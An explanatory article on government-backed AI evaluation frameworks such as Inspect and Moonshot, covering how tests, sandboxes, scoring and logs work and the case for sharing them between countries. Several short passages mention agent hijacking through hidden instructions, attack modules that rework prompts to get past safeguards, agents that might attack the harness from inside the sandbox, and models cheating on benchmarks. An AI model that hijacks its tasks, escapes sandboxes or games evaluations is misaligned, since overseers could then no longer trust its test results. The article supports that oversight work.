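# Government-backed AI evaluation tools as shared safety testing infrastructure across countries

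## What governments have released, and for whom

Government-backed AI evaluation tools are programs that public bodies have built to test AI models and published for anyone to run. The two best known are Inspect, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The United States has also published tools, although its government testers run their evaluations on Inspect. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that works on common testing methods, which raises the question of whether a few published tools could serve them all.

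### One small test

In an *evaluation*, a tester gives an AI model a set of tasks and scores the answers by fixed rules, in order to measure what the model can or will do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the online manual for the British tool, starts newcomers on a very small one. It borrows the Sally-Anne test from psychology, which checks whether a person can tell that somebody else holds a false belief. In one of the stories Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves. Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? In the pantry, since she put it there. (For Noah, who missed the move, the answer would be the bucket.)

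That story, with its question and expected answer, is a *test item*. To test GPT-4, the tester sends it a file of such items and collects the replies. Replies can be long and unfocused, so in the manual's example a language model, called the *judge model*, checks whether each one agrees with the expected answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed, named collection of items with a set way of scoring, so two laboratories that quote scores on the same benchmark have at least used the same questions.

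An *evaluation framework* is the software that sends test items to a model, runs any tools the model calls, scores the results and records them. Inspect and Moonshot are frameworks, and the Sally-Anne stories are one of many sets of test items a tester could run on them. The distinction matters because a government can publish its framework and keep its test items secret.

The Sally-Anne test can do no damage because the model only writes text, but other tests let the model act. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's testing centre, describe agent evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many turns to debug software or find security holes. For these evaluations, testers want a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the model can run code without reaching other systems. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Inspect can run untrusted model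 code in Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox, which are common systems for running software in containers or virtual machines.

An *open-source licence* is a legal text in which the owner of some code lets anyone use, change and share it. Inspect uses the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice with copies. The licence covers only the code, so anyone who wants to test GPT-4 on the Sally-Anne stories still needs an API key from OpenAI.

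### Why several governments test the same models

A *safety institute* is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI models. Some have dropped "safety" from their names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names, it has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body.

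The NIST home page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons come first), examines foreign systems for back doors, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

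A few companies build the most capable models, and people use those models nearly everywhere. An institute in Nairobi and one in Seoul therefore have reason to ask the same question about the same model, such as whether it would help a novice make a toxic chemical, and much of the answer will not depend on where the tester is. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, made a similar argument in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. He said that evaluation has to be global because developers build and deploy these systems globally.

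Sharing also avoids duplicated work, which is a more practical reason and probably a stronger one for sharing code in particular. Allaire complained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been privately writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, that nobody reviewed this work, and that they ran fewer evaluations than they would have liked.

The institutes' interests still differ. CAISSI's duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). A body with those duties can readily share a testing tool with other countries, but it may be less willing to share the decision about what counts as passing.

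### Singapore: tools for companies

Singapore moved first. According to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's guide to the country's AI rules, the government launched AI Verify in 2022 and announced the AI Verify Foundation, which brings outside developers together around the tool, on 7 June 2023. By November 2023 the code was open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is permissive like the MIT licence but also explicitly grants patent rights.

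AI Verify is voluntary and has three parts. A testing framework turns eleven principles, including safety, fairness, explainability and human oversight, into criteria that a company can check. A software toolkit runs technical tests and guides the company through checks on its processes. The third part is the resulting report, which the company may show to customers or keep private.

In October 2023 the Foundation and IMDA, Singapore's media and infocomm regulator, added a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, a programme that brings companies together to work on testing methods. It came with a draft catalogue of existing evaluations for large language models and a recommended minimum set for developers to run before a release.

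Moonshot, from the same Foundation, is a framework for testing language models. OECD's *Project Moonshot* describes it as open source and intended for developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems, who can test an application before and after deployment. It combines ready-made benchmarks, scored on a graded scale, with red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model with prompts that may make it misbehave. A web interface guides users to tests relevant to their product, and they can add their own data.

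The typical user of both Singaporean tools is a firm that has to satisfy a customer or regulator about its product, whereas the British had a different kind of user in mind.

### The United Kingdom: a tool for evaluators

The first two versions of Inspect appeared on 3 April 2024 on the Python Package Index, the public repository from which programmers install code. The release list in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows six more versions before ministers announced the tool on 10 May, which is why many accounts date it to May.

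The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presents Inspect, a software library, as a tool for users ranging from start-ups and academics to AI developers and foreign governments. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, hoped that Inspect could be "a building block" for other safety institutes. The government went further and promised that the release would "allow for a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world." A shared library may not be enough to achieve that, because two testers can use it and still choose different items, prompts and scoring rules.

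The institute released ten versions of Inspect in September 2026 alone and still labels the package a beta. The current documentation offers over 200 ready-made evaluations.

Many of those come from Inspect Evals, a companion collection that the institute announced later in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. It started with dozens of benchmarks in coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, reasoning and other fields, including several agent benchmarks that had previously taken a lot of work to set up. Allaire reported that more than 50 people had by then contributed to Inspect itself, including some from other safety institutes and from the leading AI companies.

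Much of the responsibility for the collection has since moved outside the government. Manifund's funding page, *Inspect Evals*, lists Arcadia Impact as the collection's manager. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the entry for the version of 23 November 2026, a London non-profit called Generality Labs now maintains the collection and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Outsiders can report faults and upload their *evaluation logs*, the full records of their test runs. They can also list evaluations they host elsewhere.

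The UK AI Security Institute has published two further resources. Inspect Cyber is an open-source extension for tests in which a model attacks or defends computer systems. The institute wrote it because test developers were spending their time on set-up code, and other teams then struggled to reproduce the results. The Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, contains parts of the institute's own testing set-up and advice on how to build one. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* explains that testing at scale also requires somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit calls to model providers, and the computing power to host models. Installing Inspect gives other teams the same framework the British government uses, but very little of this supporting infrastructure.

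### The United States: an older platform, and borrowed code

NIST's own platform, Dioptra, predates the boom in language-model testing. Its open-source development began in 2022, but it remained an alpha "pre-release" until 26 July 2024, according to a NIST spokesperson in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. It covers machine-learning models in general, and OECD's *Dioptra* says it is meant to help developers find out which kinds of attack would hurt their model's performance. Work by US federal employees has no copyright inside the United States. *Dioptra Test Platform* (Glasbrenner, Booth and colleagues, 2024) licenses any rights NIST does hold in the software under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which is more common for texts and images than for code.

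For language models, the American testers adopted the British framework, Inspect. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* names it as the software the centre uses to run its evaluations. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, last modified in February 2025, is a good small example of shared infrastructure. It tests for agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent carries them out. Researchers at ETH Zurich wrote the original AgentDojo. The Americans fixed bugs in it, removed some poor tasks, added new ones on mass data theft and running malicious code, and connected it to Inspect. Most of the bug fixes then went back into the Zurich version.

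Other American test material remains private. Hamin and Edelman looked for cheating in public benchmarks such as Cybench, which also comes with Inspect Evals, and in a version of CVE-Bench that they mark "internal". In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a known software vulnerability. Newer American projects also tend to use private data. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a platform that grades models on exclusive data. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre, also depends on data that its makers withhold, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

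How much more the centre will publish is uncertain. In October 2026 the administration was reportedly planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, it was still releasing guidance on method, which is different from test results or code. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

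### Was Inspect the first?

Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), from the European Commission's open-source observatory, makes two incorrect claims about Inspect, that it was the first open-source AI evaluation tool and that it was the first backed by a government.

Hogarth had contradicted the open-source claim four months earlier, in the British announcement. He credited three open language-model projects, GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia, and noted that they already published their evaluation code under open licences. The observatory quoted this statement but replaced the sentence about evaluation code with an ellipsis. EleutherAI, the volunteer research group behind GPT-NeoX and Pythia, also had a general-purpose evaluation framework in wide public use well before Inspect appeared.

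Among government-backed tools, AI Verify was about two years older than Inspect, and its code was open by November 2023. Dioptra had been in open development since 2022, though only as a pre-release.

The British government made the more careful claim that no state-backed body had previously led the development of an "AI safety testing platform" and released it for wider use. Even this claim depends on what "safety" covers, since safety is one of AI Verify's eleven principles. A defensible claim would be that Inspect was the first framework that a government safety institute built to test the abilities of advanced language models and then released for free. That is still a real distinction, but a much narrower one than the observatory claimed.

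### The Network

The institutes have had a common forum for discussing how to test since November 2024, when they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has its own evaluation platforms, is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), and the United Kingdom, which owns the most widely shared framework, became its coordinator.

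The Network does not require its members to use a common tool. Members compare methods, sometimes by testing the same models in joint exercises, and write guidance. They met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document, which builds on earlier guidance from NIST. The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, what to log, and *elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can do.

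Three members published their own papers alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, an approach similar to Moonshot's. France's asked what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but should practise "selective disclosure" by withholding data on chemical, biological and cyber dangers and the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, since publication could help attackers or let the answers leak into training data.

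People also disagree about openness, secrecy and scarce resources when they discuss shared tools. Some think governments should publish their testing tools so that any country can run its own tests and anyone can check the results. Others would publish the framework but withhold some test items and methods, because a test loses its value once models have learned the answers, and some tests are dangerous to release. Sceptics of both views reply that even when code is published, control stays with the few bodies that choose the tests and have the computing power, data and access to models.

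## How a shared testing tool works, from test item to log

In a capture-the-flag contest, security students search a computer system for a hidden string of text, the flag. Evaluators use the same puzzles to measure how well a model can hack. *Tutorial*, in the Inspect manual from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a shortened version of a benchmark of these puzzles, InterCode CTF, as an example. Suppose one of its items gives the model a copy of a disk and asks it to recover a deleted file that contains the flag.

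An Inspect test, called a *task*, has three main parts. The *dataset* holds the test items, each with a prompt, any files the model needs, and a target, which here is the correct flag. The *solver* gets an answer out of the model, and the *scorer* grades it. In outline, the flag hunt works like this:

```
for each item in the dataset:
    create a sandbox and copy in the item's files
    conversation = instructions + the item's prompt
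    attempts = 0
    solved = false

    while not solved and attempts < 3
          and conversation has fewer than 30 messages:
        reply = ask the model (conversation, list of tools, settings)
        add reply to conversation
        if reply asks for a tool:
            output = run the command in the sandbox
            add output to conversation
        if reply submits an answer:
            attempts = attempts + 1
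            solved = (target flag appears in the answer)

    score = 1 if solved, otherwise 0
    write conversation, settings and score to the log
```

The manual's version takes fewer than thirty lines of Python because Inspect supplies the loop, the tools and the logging. The tester still makes choices at every step, and most of them can change the score.

### The dataset

The test items usually start as a table in a CSV or JSON file, or on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Inspect turns each row into a *sample*, its name for a test item. Datasets rarely use Inspect's column names, so the tester often has to write a small function that matches the dataset's columns to Inspect's. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark of common sense, stores each correct answer as a number, so the function also has to turn 0 into A, 1 into B and so on. If the tester gets this wrong,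 Inspect will mark correct answers as mistakes and the run will still finish normally.

The tester also decides how many items to run. If a model can solve a proportion *p* of all items of some kind, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the model can solve half of them, a 100-item test has a standard error of five percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about ten points either side of the score. With 25 items, it extends about twenty points. Two institutes that each drew 25 items could report 40% and 60% for the same model by chance alone.

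### The solver

The solver takes the sample and returns the whole conversation. For a simple question, it may call the model once and collect the reply. The flag hunt uses an agent called `react()`, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it submits an answer.

In the manual's example, the tester gives the model three attempts and caps the conversation at 30 messages. Both limits affect the score. Suppose a model finds the flag 30% of the time with one attempt. If attempts were independent, three would raise its success rate to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. They are not really independent, because the model can see what it has already tried, but extra attempts can only help. The message cap can lower the score, because a model that searches slowly and thoroughly may fail at 30 messages and succeed at 100.

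A tester can also replace the loop with an existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, by installing a separate package. The test items stay the same, but the score then reflects both the model and the agent, so comparing it with a score from `react()` doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model.

### The tools and the sandbox

To search the disk, the model writes a request that names a tool and its input, such as a shell command. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the command in. The tool call runs in Inspect's main process, and only the work it starts, such as the shell command, runs inside the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. The output comes back as text, which Inspect adds to the conversation. As long as the isolation holds, the model cannot access the program that scores it. UK AISI has warned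 that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's Python code from inside the sandbox.

The institute's sandboxing guidance classifies isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation covers which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. *Host* isolation prevents the model from breaking out of the sandbox into the host machine. *Network* isolation limits which other systems the model can reach, including the internet.

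Testers choose these settings for safety, but they can also change the score. With internet access, the model in the disk puzzle could fairly download a recovery program, as a hacker would, but it could also cheat by looking up a published solution. Without access, it may fail because it lacks a program that any human player would have had. The tester usually describes the sandbox in a file kept with the task, which lists the software to install, so this file can affect the score as much as the prompt.

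Inspect lets testers swap one kind of sandbox for another. UK AISI offers Docker for getting started, Kubernetes for larger environments that grow and shrink with demand, and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, for high-risk tests. Other organisations have added their own sandboxes. The Vector Institute's package, listed in UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, lets testers use Podman, an alternative to Docker.

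### The connection to the model

Every model company has its own format for requests. Inspect's provider interface translates the conversation, tool descriptions and settings into each company's format, and developers can choose to keep the raw request and response in the record. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 providers and can also run a model on the tester's own hardware. To test a different model, the tester changes the model name on the command line.

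At this step, two testers can easily believe that they have tested the same model when they have not. The best-practice document that the Network published in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers several ways in which this can happen:

- Providers may serve the same model with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in at once) or different *quantisation*, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.
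- *Temperature* controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Replies vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of the way a provider processes requests in batches.
- *Reasoning effort* sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both the score and the bill.
- The developer's safeguards may be on or off. A model that refuses to hack will do badly on a hacking test whatever its ability, so an institute that gets a version without safeguards may report a much higher score than one that uses the public version.

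The Network advises evaluators to try a few items first and check that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones. This helps catch a model that isn't being served properly. The advice is sensible, but if only the developer has published a score, evaluators have to check a supposedly independent test against the developer's figure.

### The scorer

The flag hunt's scorer, `includes()`, checks whether the submitted answer contains the target text, in this case the flag. Two institutes will rarely disagree about the score for a given submission, which makes such puzzles attractive for shared testing.

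Questions with free-form answers need a judge model, as the Sally-Anne stories did. UK AISI notes in the manual that the model under test grades its own answers by default. This is convenient for beginners but bad for comparisons, because if one institute tests GPT-6 Luna and another tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither changes the setting, each model has a different judge.

The Network says that evaluators may have good reasons to prompt different models differently, but should always use the same criteria and graders when comparing outputs. They should also check a judge model against human graders on a representative sample. Testers can easily keep the judge model the same by adding one option to Inspect's command line, but they have to know that the problem exists.

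The tester also has to decide how to combine scores from repeated trials. Suppose the model tries the disk puzzle five times and succeeds twice. The average is 0.4. A measure called pass@5, which counts an item as solved if any of five trials succeeds, gives 1, and a majority vote gives 0. The right measure depends on the question. If the worry is that a criminal will use the model and keep trying, two successes in five are more than enough. A company that wants a dependable security assistant would care more about the three failures.

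### The log

Inspect records all of this in an evaluation log. In a July 2024 edition of the manual, UK AISI listed the main fields: whether the run succeeded; the task, model and time; the solvers and generation settings; every sample with its input, output, target and score; the combined results; the number of tokens used; and any messages from the program itself.

If a model found 12 of 40 flags, a reader needs the log to tell whether the other 28 were too hard, the model refused to look for them, or the sandbox was broken. Reading hundreds of long conversations takes time, so a companion package called Inspect Scout includes *scanners*, which testers can use to have a language model read the finished logs and answer a question about each conversation, such as whether the model refused.

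Testers can also change a score after the run. With the commands in UK AISI's *inspect log*, they can leave samples out of the results or score them as empty attempts. They may have a legitimate reason, such as a sandbox that crashed halfway, but anyone who compares two scores needs to know whether both testers left out the same samples.

Inspect saves logs either as JSON text or in a binary format, `.eval`, that typically takes an eighth of the space, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. UK AISI recommends opening either type with Inspect's Python functions, but people using other programming languages can have Inspect print any log as JSON. Inspect can also print the *schema*, a formal description of the fields in a log, and export the configuration of a past run.

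### What another institute needs to repeat a run

The document from the Network, which covers existing tests with automatic scoring, tells evaluators that a summary score is not enough and that they should keep:

- the full logs, with the model's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the environment;
- the judge model's logs as well as those of the model under test;
- the version of the model and the provider that served it;
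- the commit hash, an identifier for one exact saved state of the evaluation code;
- the inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration;
- labels that give the purpose of each run and its relation to other runs.

The labels matter because testers usually run a test many times before the run they report. They fix bugs, reword prompts and try different settings, and a log from one of those earlier runs can look just like the final one. The Network also wants a record of which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why.

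A tester who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a set of items may end up with a prompt that works only on those items. The Network calls this error one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The tester should not look at the final set until tuning is over.

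This makes the reported score less precise. A benchmark of 100 items would leave 20 to 30 for that score, and with 25 items the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way for a model that solves half of them, as calculated earlier. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. Small benchmarks have no easy way to avoid the problem, and the hardest agent tests tend to be small because they are expensive to write.

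Even a complete log does not guarantee an identical result. A provider may change how it serves a model, and outside testers may be unable to tell, so the Network can only ask them to document "any known serving details". Because a model's replies vary from run to run, the Network also recommends running each item several times and reporting the uncertainty of every result. The second institute should expect a score within the margin of error.

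The flag hunt is outside the document's scope. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agent tests, but for the extra problems agents raise it refers evaluators elsewhere, including to NIST and METR, a non-profit that tests models for autonomous abilities. To repeat the flag hunt, another institute would also need the description of the sandbox, the list of tools, the limits on attempts and messages, and the rules for network access. An evaluator who follows the Network's list of things to keep could still leave out the sandbox file.

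### Moonshot: recipes, attacks and grades

Singapore's Moonshot has similar parts under different names. A *recipe* combines a dataset with a scoring method and, if needed, a prompt template (the standard wording around each question). A *cookbook* is a set of recipes on a theme. *Connectors* link Moonshot to a model or a finished application, as the provider interface does in Inspect.

A recipe can also include a grading scale that turns the score into a letter from A to E. Inspect typically reports an accuracy and its standard error, and the tester decides whether a score such as 80% is good. Letters are easier for a compliance officer who has to decide whether to approve a chatbot. But somebody chose the cutoffs, and a user who accepts the grade also accepts that person's view of how much failure is tolerable, perhaps without noticing.

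In Moonshot, red teaming is a separate activity with its own screens. Testers type prompts into a chat window and can send the same prompt to several models at once. *Attack modules* automate the work by producing altered versions of a prompt, for example with some letters swapped, that might get past the model's safeguards. *Context strategies* control how much of the earlier conversation is sent with each new prompt. After a benchmark run, Moonshot produces a report that the user can open in a browser and share with colleagues.

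Moonshot's users can do most of this without programming. Anyone who builds a new test in Inspect has to write Python, but gets control over the test environment, which a safety institute needs to test whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network. The Network recommends frameworks because they help evaluators avoid the errors of writing their own code and make results easier to replicate. It gives Inspect and Moonshot as examples without preferring either.

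### Moving tests and logs between tools

A simple question-and-answer benchmark can be moved between Inspect and Moonshot fairly easily. Inspect reads CSV and JSON files, and Moonshot accepts a user's own datasets, so the tester has to rename some columns and rebuild the prompt and scoring. The same questions may still produce different scores, because a different prompt template or judge model can change the results.

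The flag hunt is much harder to move because its solver is Python code written for Inspect's classes and relies on Inspect's tools and sandbox. Somebody would have to rewrite those parts for Moonshot and then check that the new version measured the same thing, which could be more work than the translation itself.

A programmer can write a converter from Inspect's log format to another format because Inspect can print both its logs and their schema. However, no converter can restore information that the original tool never recorded. The Network has a common list of what to record but does not prescribe a common file format.

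Institutes can get a common format without agreeing on one if enough of them use the same tool. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who submit evaluations to build them in Inspect on a fixed template. Inspect's log format also has at least some use outside Inspect. The evaluation package vitals, written for the R programming language, includes a copy of Inspect's log viewer, according to *Package system files*, a note in its source code. This kind of standard takes very little effort to set up, and it gives whoever maintains Inspect a good deal of influence over what everyone's logs contain.

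### The Engineering Playbook

A tester can run the disk puzzle on a laptop with Inspect, Docker and an API key. The full benchmark could require 7,500 paid API calls for one model, based on 100 items, five trials per item and about 15 model replies in each 30-message conversation, and a safety institute tests many models.

The Engineering Playbook, which the UK AI Security Institute released on 18 June 2026, divides the infrastructure for testing at this scale into five layers. The institute promised technical explainers for the layers, with links to open-source code "where it exists". It did not specify which layers have such code, but the code for the Evaluate and Isolate layers was already public.

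| Layer | What it does | What UK AISI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Runs and scores the tests, in a way that others can reproduce and compare across providers | Code (Inspect and Inspect Evals) and documentation |
| Isolate | Contains the tests, with stronger isolation for riskier work | Code (sandbox packages) and documentation |
| Connect | Sits between researchers and model providers, so that the organisation can audit calls and control costs | Documentation; the announcement names no code |
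| Run | Gives each researcher a machine, data, computing power and a way to deploy applications | Documentation; the announcement names no code |
| Scale | Hosts the largest open-weight models on supercomputer-scale hardware | Documentation; the announcement names no code |

Most of the code for the Isolate layer comes from the sandboxing toolkit, which UK AISI released on 7 August 2025. The toolkit includes the Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox plugins and the guidance on the three axes of isolation. UK AISI also lists a package for virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's rented computing service.

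Documentation is very useful for Connect and Run, since a competent engineering team could build both from a good description. It is less useful for Scale. The largest *open-weight* models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download) are far too big for an ordinary computer, and an institute that has read how the UK AI Security Institute hosts them still has to obtain the hardware. The UK institute suggests that organisations use the five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI", which they could do if they also had the funding.

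### Four things a country could share

Sharing AI tests can refer to sharing software, test items, the means to run tests, or the judgement of what a result means. The flag hunt involves all four, and a country can share some of them much more easily than others.

*Software* is the easiest part to share. Inspect, the sandbox packages and the task code cost almost nothing to copy, and Britain loses nothing when Kenya installs them. A new user still needs people who understand the code, but they can start with the example in the manual.

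*Test items* are just as easy to copy, but publishing them risks *contamination*, in which a model learns the answers in training and scores higher without being more capable. The Network notes that evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the questions or the answers private. If the British published the flag hunt with an empty dataset, other countries could write their own questions, but their scores would not be directly comparable with the British ones.

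*The means to run tests* are computing power and access to models, which nobody can copy. Two institutes cannot use the same part of a supercomputer at once, and a model's developer decides who may test an unreleased version or one without safeguards. Countries can share them by lending computing time, paying for it jointly, or running a test on another country's behalf. These arrangements require an agreement and usually money, whereas anyone can download Inspect without asking.

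*Judging what a result means* is the hardest part to share. Suppose a model finds 12 of the 40 flags. Whether this should worry a government depends on how hard the flags were, how a human beginner would have done, how closely the puzzles resemble a real attack, and how much risk the government is willing to accept. Experts in different countries might agree about how hard the flags were. They have much less reason to agree about acceptable risk, since a country with weak defences may have more to fear from the same model. The Network left the interpretation of results out of its document.

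People also make judgements before the run, when they choose the items, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. A country that receives the full log can see most of those choices and draw its own conclusions, even if it could not have afforded to run the test, whereas a country that receives only a grade has to trust the judgement of whoever awarded it.

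## The case for publishing the tools

In the British government's May 2024 announcement of Inspect's release, Ian Hogarth argued that successful collaboration on safety testing requires "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, gave a similar reason two years later in a statement that the UK AI Security Institute published with its Engineering Playbook. He had wanted "a strong technical foundation for governments, researchers, and labs to collaborate on testing". Both statements combine several arguments, some of which have much better support than others.

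### Building it once

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. All code has the first property, and Inspect's licence gives it the second. Suppose *n* institutes each need a framework that costs *C* to build, and that learning and adapting somebody else's costs *s*. They spend *nC* in total if each builds its own, but *C* + (*n* − 1)*s* if one builds a framework and publishes it for the rest. With invented figures of £2 million for *C* and £100,000 for *s*, the Network's ten members would spend £20 million building separately or £2.9 million sharing one framework.

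The sum leaves out the maintainers' time, which runs short as the number of users grows. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then managed Inspect Evals, asked for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. It reported that growing numbers of users and contributors were adding to its work. Even so, it valued everything it had delivered under its government contracts since January at about £110,000, which is very little for a collection that both British and American government testers were using.

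Britain had reasons to pay for Inspect rather than wait for somebody else to do so, as usually happens with public goods. It needed the tool for its own work. Husain (2025) reports in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, his notes on a talk by Allaire, that nearly all of the institute's automated evaluations ran on Inspect. Britain also gets improvements from publishing the tool. Art O'Cathain, an engineer at the institute, said in a statement for the Manifund appeal that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals had helped guide work on Inspect itself.

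Ministers also wanted prestige. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who approved the release, said that it put "UK ingenuity at the heart of the global effort to make AI safe". This motive does not weaken the economic argument, because other countries get the same code whatever Britain's reasons for publishing it.

### Letting outsiders check the method

In *Case Study*, an article for the open-source association OpenUK, Allaire (2024) gave most weight to trust. He argued that independent researchers can review an open platform's methods and results, which should help persuade policymakers who are sceptical of AI.

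The US agency CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models about two months old. Outsiders have good reason to check the work when a US agency rates a Chinese company's model lower than the company does, and they can check some of it. CAISI stated that it ran its agent tests with Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, the same loop as in the flag hunt, and it published the token budgets. Anyone with enough hardware can download both the model and the agent, rerun a public benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, and look for mistakes.

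Outsiders can examine the evaluation tool, but they have to trust CAISI for part of the finding. They cannot rerun PortBench, a programming test that the agency keeps private, on which DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Open code also does no good if nobody reviews it. Before its Manifund appeal, Arcadia Impact asked users of Inspect Evals for feedback and got detailed replies from six staff at the British institute and two at CAISI. The replies showed that users distrusted some of the shared evaluations enough to run their own quality checks, which Arcadia said "wastes time and duplicates effort". A badly configured tool, or a model that had found a way to cheat, could also produce a wrong score without any error message.

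In 2024 Allaire complained that organisations were duplicating one another's unreviewed code. A year later they were sharing code but still duplicating the checks on it. This is progress, because a fault that one team finds can be fixed for everybody, but the maintainers now accept code changes only from approved contributors. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, developers of new evaluations have had to host the code themselves since 8 May 2026, and most quality checks no longer block a listing. Their results indicate how reliable an evaluation seems to be, so that users can decide whether to use it.

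### Starting without a large team

The UK AI Security Institute says every team attempting serious evaluation has had to develop its supporting infrastructure from scratch. Without a working sandbox and ready-made tests, a new institute with three engineers may not be able to test anything in its first year. For countries outside the small group that builds advanced AI, this is probably the most important argument for publishing the tools, but it also has the weakest public evidence. The UK institute reports that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect and the sandboxing toolkit, but it doesn't name them.

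Singapore applied the same argument to companies. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches One of the World's First LLM Evaluation Toolkits* (2024) describes Moonshot's launch as an open beta on 31 May 2024, three weeks after the British announcement. The toolkit would let businesses test their applications against specific benchmarks, including ones on local languages and cultural contexts. A bank in Jakarta whose chatbot answers customers in Indonesian can't learn much from an English test, and it is unlikely to employ specialists who write evaluations.

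IBM, DataRobot, the telecoms company Singtel and the state investment company Temasek helped the Singaporean developers fit the tool to industry's needs. The US-ASEAN Business Council saw the launch as part of Singapore's effort to play a role in global AI standards, so Singapore, like Britain, had something to gain from giving its tool away.

### Who uses the tools

UK AISI describes its tools as the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in the world. In June 2026 it counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect, up from just over 50 in late 2024. This count is a poor measure of use because it covers everyone whose change the maintainers have accepted, however small, but leaves out people who only run the software. The institute also overstates the number of ready-made evaluations as more than 200. The maintainers of Inspect Evals count over 120 evaluations, which contain over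 200 tasks because one benchmark can include several.

Users' own accounts are better evidence. On 13 November 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced that it would replace its own framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of samples, with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* acknowledges that Apollo would have less control over design, would wait longer for features it wanted, and might spend weeks rewriting its tests. But Apollo had found it "quite painful" to move its tests into partners' frameworks, and it was impressed that Allaire's team had added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

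Apollo Research switched to Inspect partly because of features it expected the developers to add. The UK AI Security Institute's later account of the decision is a little too flattering, because it sounds as though Inspect already had those features. The institute writes that Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and interpretability tools.

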